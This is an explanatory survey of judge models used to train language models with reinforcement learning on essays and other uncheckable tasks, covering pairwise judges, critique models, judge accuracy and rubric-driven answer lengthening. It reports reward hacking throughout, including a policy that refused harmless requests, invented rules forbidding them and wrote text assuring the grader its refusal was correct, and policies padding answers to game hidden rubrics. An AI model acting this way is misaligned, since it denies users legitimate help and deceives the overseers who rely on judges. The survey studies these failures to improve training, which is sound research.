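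The pairwise judge was less accurate than the scalar model but produced the better policy. Training with the pairwise judge raised the score on an in-house writing test from 1.23 to 3.84, while training with the scalar model raised it only to 2.83. The policy trained on the scalar model sometimes wrote gibberish, and about 22% of its average answer explained or praised the answer itself, compared with 4% for Writing-Zero. But the policy trained on the scalar model scored higher on WritingBench, a public benchmark (8.87 against 8.29), so the pairwise judge's advantage depends on trusting the in-house test. That test used another scalar reward model, which Jia and colleagues found to agree well with human ratings.

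People also judged a second policy, Writing-R1, which started from a model that could already write well. On 166 prompts, they preferred Writing-R1 47 times, preferred its starting model 13 times, and otherwise called it a draw. When they compared Writing-R1 with a policy trained with the scalar model, they preferred Writing-R1 28 times and the other policy 18 times, a gap that could be chance. The pairwise and scalar set-ups also differed in the form of the judge, the amount of data used to train it and the training algorithm, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from comparing essays in pairs.

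### Critique models

A critique model is a judge that derives its score from a written assessment. Writing-Zero's judge lists principles that suit the prompt, criticises both texts against them, and then scores each from 0 to 10. Jia and colleagues adapted this judge from DeepSeek's critique model, which Liu, Wang and colleagues built from Google's open model Gemma-2-27B in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025).

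Liu and colleagues trained their critique model in two stages, using prompts for which they knew the preferred answer. First, they had an existing model write several assessments of each set of answers. They discarded the assessments that gave the top score to the wrong answer, along with the prompts where every assessment was right, and trained the critique model to imitate the rest. Then the critique model wrote its own assessments and was trained with GRPO, using a reward of +1 when the preferred answer got the highest score and −1 otherwise. *RM-R1* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar sequence because imitation alone tends to overfit to patterns in the example assessments.

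The written part could help by making the judge settle on suitable criteria before it scores. In a preliminary test on hard chat questions, Gemma-2-27B picked the better answer 59.1% of the time with no principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with a selected set written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o did about as well with its own principles (75.9%) as with none (76.1%), and slightly better with the selected set (77.8%). The selected set kept only principles that had led to correct verdicts. These results show that good principles help, but a judge can't select them this way for a new essay, which has no known correct verdict.

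Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) found in *J1* that a critique model trained with reinforcement learning wrote criteria for each case, drafted its own reference answers and revised its initial judgments.

Critique models also make voting possible because they can write several different assessments of the same answer, whereas a scalar model gives it the same score every time. Liu and colleagues add up the scores from these assessments, so eight scores from 1 to 10 become a total from 8 to 80, with fewer ties. They also trained a second model to spot poor assessments and leave them out of the vote. Voting has limits when the judge is weak, though. Eight votes raised the accuracy of Jia and colleagues' judge on creative writing from 57.5% to only 59.2%.

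JudgeLRM shows how far reinforcement learning can improve a small judge. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, trained models with three and seven billion parameters to reason about two answers and then score each from 1 to 10. The reward for a judgment could reach 4.2 points:

- 1 point for the correct format
- 2 points for ranking the answers correctly (−1.5 for getting it wrong)
- up to 1 point for scores close to the reference scores, which came from GPT-4
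- 0.2 points for a correct ranking with a gap at least as wide as the reference gap

On PandaLM, a test set with human verdicts, the seven-billion-parameter JudgeLRM model reached an F1 score (a measure combining precision and recall) of 75.1. The same base model scored 59.8 without further training and 68.0 after learning to imitate labelled judgments, while the far larger DeepSeek-R1 scored 72.5. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with the human verdicts slightly more often than JudgeLRM did, 78.7% of the time compared with 78.3%. Adding a small bonus for longer reasoning lowered JudgeLRM's F1 score to 71.3. None of these figures comes from training a policy on JudgeLRM's scores.

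### Models that grade themselves

A policy can also be its own judge. The Chinese company Moonshot AI uses this method for its 2025 model Kimi K2. For tasks such as creative writing, K2 compares pairs of its own answers using rubrics. Some rubrics state general values, some aim to block known forms of reward hacking, and people wrote others for particular tasks. K2 also trains on problems with checkable answers, and the results keep updating it as a judge. Moonshot hopes that this training also makes K2 a better judge of essays. It may, but spotting a wrong integral and spotting a question-begging premise could be quite different skills.

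*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) reports encouraging results on a task where a program can verify success. A four-billion-parameter policy that wrote and scored its own rubrics reached an average success rate of 74.84%, compared with 73.10% when a much larger Kimi model did both jobs. The self-grading policy reached 72.26% without training on verified outcomes, so the improvement came from a check that isn't available for essays.

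### Training the judge on the policy's own answers

RLLM, a Meta method described by Aggarwal and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning twice, first to train the judge and then to train the policy on the judge's scores. The judge learns from the policy's own answers. In the main experiments, the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 answers to each hard mathematics problem, and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled them right or wrong. A judge based on Qwen3-32B then trained on 18,774 of these answers, with a reward of 1 when its verdict matched the label and 0 otherwise. This training raised the judge's accuracy from 70% to 81%.

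The table shows the policy's average score on five mathematics competitions after training with different judges, none of which saw a reference answer.

| Judge | Policy's average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 35.2 |
| Best of three scalar reward models | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, no judge training | 38.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, no judge training | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, no judge training | 41.9 |
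| Qwen3-32B, trained on a Llama model's answers | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on Qwen3-8B's answers | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on the policy's own answers | 43.4 |

Training the judge on other models' answers made it better at judging those models, but no more useful for training this policy. The differences are only a point or two, but they fit Gao and colleagues' finding that a proxy is most reliable on answers close to those it was trained on. They also suggest a limit to RLLM, which trains its judge on answers from the policy before training and doesn't update the judge as the policy changes. The method also doesn't work with every judge. Training Qwen3-1.7B to judge its own answers barely changed its accuracy (56.6% to 56.9%), and the resulting policy scored slightly lower than the one trained with the untrained judge.

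Aggarwal and colleagues present RLLM as a single method for both checkable and uncheckable tasks, but they trained judges only for mathematics. For chat and creative writing, they used Qwen3-1.7B to compare pairs of responses without training it as a judge, as in the earlier table. Its creative-writing result of 14.7% was better than that of the scalar reward model Skywork (8.4%) and slightly below that of Athene (15.8%), another scalar reward model, although Athene did much worse on hard prompts. Training a judge for essays in the same way would require labels, which the method gets from a stronger model's ratings. The judge would then learn that model's preferences, including any tendency to favor fluent but bad arguments.

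### What comparisons and critiques lose

If all four promise essays misrepresent Kant, a pairwise judge still picks a winner, and the policy becomes more likely to write like it. Pointwise scores don't entirely prevent this, because GRPO subtracts the group's average and so still reinforces any essay that scores above it. But a pointwise judge could give all four essays the same low mark, which would leave the policy unchanged, and a developer could see that the marks were low.

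Win rates also can't show whether a model is improving. They always average 1/2 within a group, so the average reward stays flat whether the essays are getting better or worse. Jia and colleagues had to train a separate reward model to track Writing-Zero's progress. A developer who relies on comparisons needs a similar outside measure, and none exists for philosophical essays.

A critique may also not be the reason for the score that follows it. The reward for Liu and colleagues' model depends on its scores, and the reward for JudgeLRM depends on its scores and format. Suppose a judge prefers essay A because it is longer, but writes that A answers the strongest objection. If A is the correct choice, the judge earns full reward, and training reinforces the false explanation along with the correct verdict. Liu and colleagues saw something similar when they told their model the right answer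 in advance to get more training examples. The model sometimes cut its critique short, especially on reasoning tasks, and still gave the correct scores.

In RLLM, the policy receives only the judge's score, not the critique, so a critique that identifies a faulty premise in an essay's third paragraph doesn't help GRPO single out that paragraph. The critique is mainly useful to the judge, if writing it improves the verdict, and to developers checking the judge's work. Developers could test the critiques by removing the scores and asking a second model which essay each critique favours. If the second model often can't tell, or picks the essay the judge scored lower, the critiques are a poor guide to what the policy is learning.

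Developers could also reward the content of critiques. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) trained a model to comment on short stories. They rewarded comments that were specific to the story, led to improvements and addressed the story's biggest problem. The rewards came from three small models trained on human ratings. Their scores correlated strongly with people's ratings of specificity (0.87), but much less with ratings of whether the comment found the biggest problem (0.54). A critique of a philosophical essay also needs to find the biggest problem, which is often harder to find than a missing sentence in a story.

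## How accurate must the judge be?

All judge models make mistakes, and the more accurate ones usually cost more to run. Two papers from autumn 2026 disagree only slightly about how much this matters. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) concludes that training is robust to erroneous rewards. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rubrics fixed and finds that changing the judge substantially changes the trained policy. But in both papers, some judges train much better policies than others, and a cheap judge sometimes beats an expensive one. A much longer experiment at Meta and Yale gives more reason to worry, because its policies trained long enough to exploit their judges' weaknesses.

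### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a judge marks an essay on ten yes-or-no criteria of equal weight, and each verdict has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. An essay that meets eight criteria gets 6.8 points on average (8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2), and an essay that meets five gets 5. The better essay still scores higher on average, but the gap shrinks from 3 points to 1.8, and the worse essay scores higher in about one comparison in ten. Over thousands of comparisons these mistakes largely cancel out, so the policy learns more slowly but in the right direction.

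A second judge makes only one kind of mistake. On one of its ten criteria, "answers the strongest objection", it passes any essay that announces a reply, even if the reply changes the subject. If a fifth of the essays in a test set contain such empty replies, only 2% of the judge's verdicts are wrong, compared with 20% for the first judge. But training rewards empty replies as much as real ones, and empty replies are easier to write. If every essay ends up with one, the judge's error rate rises to only 10%, still half the first judge's, even though the policy has learned nothing about answering objections.

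The evidence on random errors comes mostly from programming, where researchers can flip test results on purpose. Plesner and colleagues cite their own earlier study, in which flipping up to 20% of the results lowered the policy's score by about one point. They also cite a 2026 paper by Zhu and Kang whose title calls noisy data "destructive" to this kind of training, so even random errors may do harm.

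### Cheap judges that worked

In the new study, Plesner and colleagues used 12 existing models as judges, without adding artificial errors, to train Qwen3 policies on medical, legal and financial rubrics. Three strong reference judges from different companies (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) then graded the policies. The study also measured each training judge's agreement with these three models. The table shows some of the results on hard medical questions, where an F1 of 1 means perfect agreement about which criteria an answer meets.

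| Training judge | Agreement (F1) | Score of 8B policy | Score of 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| None (before training) | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The results for Gemma 4 26B support the paper's title. A policy trained with it as the judge was as good as any other, and grading a thousand answers with it cost about $0.45, compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6. But nobody trained a policy on Claude's verdicts, which might have produced a better one.

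The other results in the table don't suggest much robustness. Qwen3 8B agreed with the reference judges as often as Gemma 4 26B did, but the larger policy trained with it fell to half its starting score, and Plesner and colleagues could not explain why. LFM2 24B matched the reference verdicts only 52% of the time, which is close to chance. With LFM2 as the judge, the 8B policy still improved a little, but the smallest policy collapsed, and by step 49 its average answer was about one token long. The study didn't repeat runs under controlled conditions, so gaps of a few points could be luck, but these collapses are much larger.

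Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, report that a cheap judge did better than a larger one. Their judge was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its written verdict. They gave Qwen3-1.7B a question, an answer and a criterion, and trained the probe to predict whether GPT-4o would mark the criterion as met. The 500 labelled answers cost about $2.43. Using the probe's scores as rewards raised the score of the model being trained from 0.232 to 0.643 on science rubrics. Using written verdicts from the larger Qwen3-8B raised it to 0.594 and took more than ten times as much judging time.

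The probe, whose policy scored higher, was the more accurate judge on fixed answers, with a macro-F1 (F1 averaged over met and unmet criteria) of 0.835 against 0.609 for the larger judge. The comparison also favored the probe because it had learned from GPT-4o's labels and GPT-4o graded the final policies. The two policies' scores come from 100 questions and one training run each, and their confidence intervals overlap (0.573–0.708 and 0.523–0.662).

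The probe's errors were also more balanced. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote out its verdicts, 33.7% of them wrongly passed a criterion and 4.2% wrongly failed one. For the probe on the same model, the figures were 6.7% and 9.0%. The written verdicts tended to pass an answer that mentioned a criterion's topic but left out what it specifically required. A policy could exploit that by mentioning every topic in the rubric.

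From the 1.7B model upwards, more accurate probes trained worse policies. Probes on the 4B and 8B models had macro-F1 scores of 0.851 and 0.864, but their policies scored only 0.588 and 0.506. The 0.6B probe didn't fit this pattern. It was the least accurate (0.793), and its policy scored 0.562. Xie and colleagues examined eight groups of four answers from late in training and found that the 8B probe gave every answer in a group nearly the same, almost perfect score. A judge like this can be accurate on a varied test set and still give GRPO almost nothing to learn from.

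### Same rubrics, different judges

Liu, Harrington and colleagues used the rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards* to train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, once with each of five judges. The untrained model scored 0.257 on HealthBench. Scores after training ranged from 0.296 with Gemini-2.5-flash-lite as the judge to 0.339 with GPT-4o-mini. Switching from the worst judge to the best therefore raised the score slightly more than training with the worst judge did.

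The study shows that the choice of judge matters, but it doesn't show that accuracy matters, because it never measured how accurate the judges were. It also fits the cheap-judge results better than one might expect, because GPT-4o, at $18.42 per training run, trained a slightly worse policy than GPT-4o-mini, at about a dollar.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench test, which favoured the policy it had trained. When GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from an unrelated family, graded the same answers, that policy's score fell from 33.9% to 30.8%. The policy trained by DeepSeek-V3.1 barely changed (33.8% to 33.2%) and became the best of the single-judge policies regraded. Scores still differed by nearly five points depending on which judge had trained the policy. The judge's effect was less certain on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. The policies scored from 34.5% to 40.6% in the main test, but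 averaging over ten orderings of the answer options narrowed the range to between 36.1% and 38.4%, and the untrained model scored 37.0%.

The judges' disagreements were systematic, so asking the same judge again wouldn't remove them. In four additional runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, the two gave very different ratings to about a quarter of 25,600 answers, and GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.61% of those cases. One question asked whether a doctor may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the answer to say no. An answer that said overriding the refusal could be justified got 4.99 out of 5 from GPT-4o-mini and 1.96 from DeepSeek. Under GRPO, overrating every answer equally does no harm, but overrating the answers that break a rule removes the incentive to follow it.

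Using two judges might. A plain average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's ratings trained a policy that scored 0.307, between the scores from using either judge alone, so Liu, Harrington and colleagues also tried weighting each judge by its confidence. The training code reads the probability that a judge assigns to each rating from 1 to 5, and gives the judge a weight of

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + \text{variance of its rating}}$$

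Suppose one judge assigns equal probability to ratings of 3 and 5. Its average rating is 4, with a variance of 1, so its weight is 1/2. If the other judge assigns all its probability to a rating of 2, its weight is 1, and the combined rating is (½ × 4 + 1 × 2) / 1.5, or about 2.7. A second rule discards this answer because the two average ratings differ by more than 1.2 points. The code replaces the answer's reward with the average reward of the remaining answers in its group, so the answer's advantage is zero. Training with both rules, and with DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini as judges, produced a policy that scored 0.364, the highest score in the study. That policy also ranked first when GLM-5.3-Flash did the grading.

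The size of that gain is uncertain. With the Gemini and DeepSeek pair, relaxing the cut-off so that the code dropped 2% of answers instead of 5% lowered the policy's score from 0.330 to 0.273. Such a small change in the data seems unlikely to cause a drop of almost six points, so scores may vary as much between two runs of the same set-up as between two judges. Dropping disputed answers could also hurt training on philosophy, because judges may disagree about essays with unfamiliar arguments, and the policy would then learn nothing from those essays.

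### Which properties make a judge useful?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, kept the same judge models but changed how the judges gave verdicts, then compared the resulting policies across 16 combinations of policy, judge and test set.

Ratings from 0 to 10 trained better policies than true-or-false verdicts in 10 of the 16 comparisons, though they weren't consistently more accurate. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate in all four settings but trained the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues point to two likely reasons: ratings produced fewer ties, and they changed less when the researchers repeated or reworded the request. If six of eight essays score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, and GRPO gives the six best essays the same advantage.

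Ties don't explain everything, though. In one medical setting, asking GPT-OSS-20B for a verdict without a critique raised the share of groups with identical rewards from 6.2% to 38.8%. Such groups give the policy no signal, yet it still did as well on the held-out medical questions (0.323 against 0.321). Ten wins out of sixteen is also weak evidence, since chance alone would produce at least that many 23% of the time.

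The order of the verdict and the critique made a more consistent difference. In 12 of the 16 settings, policies did best when the judge gave its verdict before its critique. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing a bad critique first can lead a weak judge to a wrong verdict. But a critique written after the verdict can't affect it, so giving the verdict first should work about as well as asking for no critique, which was best in only three settings. The wording of the prompt, or chance, must account for some of the difference.

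Marking all the criteria in one call saved money but usually made the judge less accurate and produced more ties. The smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, also passed more criteria when it marked them together, especially those early or in the middle of the list. A criterion's position can therefore affect how likely the judge is to pass it.

### What happened in longer training

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reported the Meta and Yale experiment in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a strong model in place of human judgment. This reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of its scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate it.

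Some of these judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to give a score straight away. Others, with up to 8 billion parameters, learned to reason first. They imitated the reference judge's written reasoning along with its scores, and then practised with reinforcement learning. Their reward for a score $\hat{s}$, when the reference judge gave $s$, was

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

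so an exact match earned 1 and a miss by three points earned 0.89. Liu, Yu and colleagues then trained three policies on these judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps, and had the reference judge grade them on 1,000 separate prompts.

All the policies trained on non-reasoning judges eventually hacked them. The training judge's scores climbed towards 9 while the reference judge's scores fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, much as Gao and colleagues had found with larger proxies, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent the fall. Neither a penalty for moving away from the starting policy nor giving the judge rubrics that the reference judge had written helped.

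With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores kept rising, slowly at first and then steeply after about 700 to 1,000 steps. But when the researchers read the answers of the policy based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked. In the 100 examples they inspected, it consistently refused harmless requests, invented rules that forbade them, and added text assuring the grader that the refusal was correct. The researchers rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to target this pattern, but the judge still gave the answers high scores.

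The answers also deceived GPT-4.1, another company's model, which picks the winners on Arena-Hard. In creative writing, where the opponent is Gemini-2.0-flash, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, between Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on hard prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. Its answers made up requirements for the task, and GPT-4.1 tended to mark the rival answer down for missing them. The policies based on the two Qwen models did not score this high on Arena-Hard.

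The next table shows how closely each training judge agreed with the reference judge on fixed answers (Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect) and what happened in training.

| Training judge | Agreement | Reference judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell as hacking set in |
| 8B, long imitated reasoning | 89.3 | Very high |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell as hacking set in |
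| 8B, medium-length imitated reasoning | 86.0 | Better, but mostly below the long version |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Fell as hacking set in |
| 4B, long imitated reasoning | 85.9 | Very high |
| 8B, short imitated reasoning | 79.9 | Fell as hacking set in |

Three judges with agreement of about 86 led to three different outcomes. Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that access to the reference judge's reasoning is essential, perhaps because it gives the smaller judge more detailed supervision than scores alone. The deceptive answers suggest another explanation, which is that a judge that imitates the reference judge's reasoning may also pick up its blind spots, so that answers that fool the smaller judge also fool the reference judge. If so, the "very high" rows in the table are cases of reward hacking that the reference judge couldn't detect.

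### What agreement on a fixed test set predicts

Agreement is useful for ruling out very poor judges such as LFM2 24B, and it was a fairly good guide to the other judges except Qwen3 8B, which failed for reasons agreement didn't capture. Plesner and colleagues estimated how much agreement could explain of the variation in policy scores associated with the choice of judge. Accuracy accounted for about 65% of this variation when they left out the Qwen3 8B judge. When they included that judge and looked only at the 8B policy, the best agreement measure accounted for about 10%.

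Agreement usually pools verdicts on answers to many different prompts, while GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. A more relevant test would give the judge several of the policy's answers to one prompt and check whether it ranks them correctly and how often it gives them the same score. The results would apply only to the version of the policy tested.

The length of training also matters. The policies in *Judging the Judges* produced 6,400 answers per run, those of Xie and colleagues 25,600, and the medical policies of Plesner and colleagues about 96,000. In the Meta and Yale experiment, the reference judge's scores began to climb steeply only after the policies had produced at least 700,000 answers. The studies that found cheap judges good enough used short runs, so they can't rule out the same climb in longer ones.

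Even perfect agreement with a reference judge cannot reveal an error that both judges share. For philosophical essays, a developer could measure agreement with human experts instead, though they also disagree with one another. The developer can at least measure agreement again on answers from later in training and have people read some of them. Liu, Yu and colleagues discovered the deceptive answers by reading them, while the training judge and the reference judge were both giving high scores.

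## Why does training on rubrics make answers longer?

Policies trained on rubric scores tend to write much longer answers. In the main medical experiment of Mahmoud and colleagues, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained the same starting model on the same medical questions with a different judge, and its answers grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters. Some of this growth comes from judges giving answers credit they haven't earned. But answers also get longer under a good judge, because most rubrics reward what an answer includes and hardly penalise padding.

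### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct twice on medical questions and twice on science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge in one run of each pair and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in the other. On answers from before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel of three reference judges on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of each.

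These figures don't show how much of a policy's later improvement comes from the judge's mistakes. To measure that, the researchers had the policy answer the same 300 test questions after every 25 training steps. They then looked only at new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge marked as met now but not 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these credits, by weight, that all three reference judges reject:

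$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

If the promise essays gain credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

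By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the whole panel rejected about two in three new credits. This share could rise even without growing exploitation of the judge, because once real improvement slows, fewer new credits are deserved and verdicts that flip by chance make up more of the total. Still, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then slipped to 0.277, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. Each set-up had only one training run, so small differences could be due to chance, but policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in exploitation under GPT-4o-mini.

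The rates for GPT-OSS-120B are harder to interpret, because the panel isn't clearly right when the two disagree. Compared with medical experts' verdicts, GPT-OSS-120B had a macro-F1 score of 80.2, and the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9.

To find out how the training judges went wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe 53,447 of the rejected credits and a smaller model sort the descriptions. Three errors came up repeatedly. The essay examples in the table are invented.

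| Error | Share | Criterion | What the essay does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "States the opposing argument and answers it" | States it and moves on |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | "Explains why breaking a promise wrongs the person who received it" | Says that promises matter, and the judge fills in the reason |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | "Explains Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same principle" | Describes Kant's rule against using people merely as means |

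GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of the three types was nearly the same. All three types make it easier to earn credit by touching on many topics than by covering one properly, which may be why medical answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 2.8 times with GPT-OSS-120B. The better judge reduced the growth, but most of it remained.

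### When the rubric favours the worse answer

Mahmoud and colleagues then had the reference panel compare the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to its starting model. The panel's judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
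|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85.

However, the judges without the rubric were not neutral about length, because they were told to score an answer listing many items with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate one. Such instructions can greatly affect the results. Ryu and colleagues tested an experimental policy whose answers averaged about 6,700 characters. It beat the starting model in 20.7% of comparisons under Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions and in 88.6% under a different prompt. Ryu and colleagues didn't report a win rate under that different prompt for a policy trained on an ordinary rubric score, so it's unclear how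 much the 78.4% depends on the wording of the instructions.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose that an imbalance in the rubrics makes answers longer. An answer meets a presence-based criterion by including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, and an absence-based criterion by avoiding something, such as a false or irrelevant claim. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, presence-based ones carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The imbalance is understandable, because it's much easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead or go off topic.

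Suppose the rubric for the promise essay has nine presence-based criteria and one absence-based criterion, "contains nothing irrelevant", all with equal weight.

| Essay | Presence-based criteria met | Stays relevant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 4 of 9 | Yes | 0.5 |
| Padded | 8 of 9 | No | 0.8 |

The padded essay loses 0.1 for irrelevance at its first digression and nothing for any after that. The tight essay would score higher only if the absence-based criterion weighed more than four of the others combined, or about 31% of the total.

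HealthBench is less lopsided, with 76.1% of its weight on presence and 22.5% on absence, and the trained policy's overall quality fell by only 0.24 points there. But this was the same policy answering different questions, so the result doesn't show that training on a more balanced rubric would produce a better policy.

### Writing for a hidden list

The policy writes without access to the rubric, which probably explains much of the length. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the medical rubrics in the untrained model's instructions, the panel scored its answers 0.75. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini, writing without the rubrics, never scored above 0.38. So the model could already write most of what the criteria required, but it had no information about which criteria would be graded.

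A model that can't see the rubric can score high by covering everything the rubric might list. If an extra paragraph has a one-in-five chance of meeting a criterion worth 0.1, it adds 0.02 to the score on average. Once the essay has lost its mark for relevance, adding that paragraph doesn't lower the score any further.

Ryu and colleagues' policy may have kept adding text until it reached their 2,000-token limit. That is roughly 9,000 characters of English, and the policy's answers averaged 9,195. When asked whether allergies cause coughing, it answers the question, wishes the user well and signs off as "Qwen". It then adds a list of warning signs, signs off again, repeats its advice in more detail, signs off a third time and starts discussing medication again.

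One paper measures recall, the weighted share of the rubric that an answer covers, and precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct. Training on the ordinary rubric score raised recall from 22.6% to 35.7% and lowered precision from 46.6% to 25.5%.

Longer answers also contain more mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues counted the factual claims in answers to the same questions at eight points in training. They compared answers only within each question, because hard questions get lower rubric scores and more errors, which hides the pattern when all questions are pooled. As answers met more presence-based criteria, they got longer (a correlation of 0.53), made more claims (0.44) and made more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were wrong was not correlated with the number of these criteria met (−0.01).

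If an answer grows from 20 claims to 50 and 10% of them are still wrong, it contains five errors instead of two. This could explain part of the fall in factual correctness, since the panel's scale for that rating is based on the number of errors. The added errors also matter more in an argument than in a list, because one false premise can undo a conclusion that depends on it.

These correlations are weak evidence about cause. Any two things that rise steadily during training will correlate, whether or not one produces the other.

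The extra text is sometimes useful. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), rubric training also lengthened a model's reasoning and answers, and made it fail slightly more of the criteria that prohibit invented content. But penalising long reasoning lowered the model's benchmark score from 24.6 to 20.91, below its score before rubric training.

### A signal for when to stop

Running three expensive reference judges throughout training costs a lot, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They call it the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to a question with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then compute how probable those answers are under the same policy with and without the rubric:

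$$\Delta = \text{average per token of } \big[\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, rubric})\big]$$

Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, a gap of −0.4. If training raises the figure without the rubric to −0.6 and leaves the other unchanged, the gap shrinks to −0.1. A gap near zero means the policy writes much as it would if it could see the rubric.

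Within each run, the gap closely tracked the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training score kept rising almost to the end, but the gap stopped closing partway through, within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked. A developer could stop training at that point without consulting any other judge, though the benefit was modest. Across three sizes of medical policy, stopping at the training score's peak lowered the panel's score by 0.45% to 1.81% from its best, while stopping when the gap was smallest lowered it by at most 0.13%.

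The gap also can't reveal that a rubric has the wrong criteria, only that a policy has stopped learning to meet them. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, but judges without the rubric ranked the resulting policy below its starting model.

### Is the imbalance really the cause?

Editing answers and rescoring them gives more direct evidence than correlations do. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) did this with 300 medical answers from an untrained model, using an ordinary weighted rubric. The table gives the change in reward on a 100-point scale.

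| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Add correct, relevant material that nobody requested | +22.7 |
| Name another item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |

Extra material also raised the reward by 10.8 to 18.9 points in science, dialogue and writing. An answer could therefore lose its most important sentence and still get a higher reward by naming one more item.

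Training Qwen3-4B on this kind of reward raised its coverage of HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The paper uses this second set to measure whether an answer is appropriate for the user. In response to "My baby has a fever", one trained policy wrote 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which is that the answer should not bury the advice to seek emergency care. The size of the fall depends on the judge, since it was only 8 points when the judge was a model from the same family as the training judge.

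The researchers then changed one thing at a time, with three training runs for each version.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Same, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Same, with more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 12,400 |
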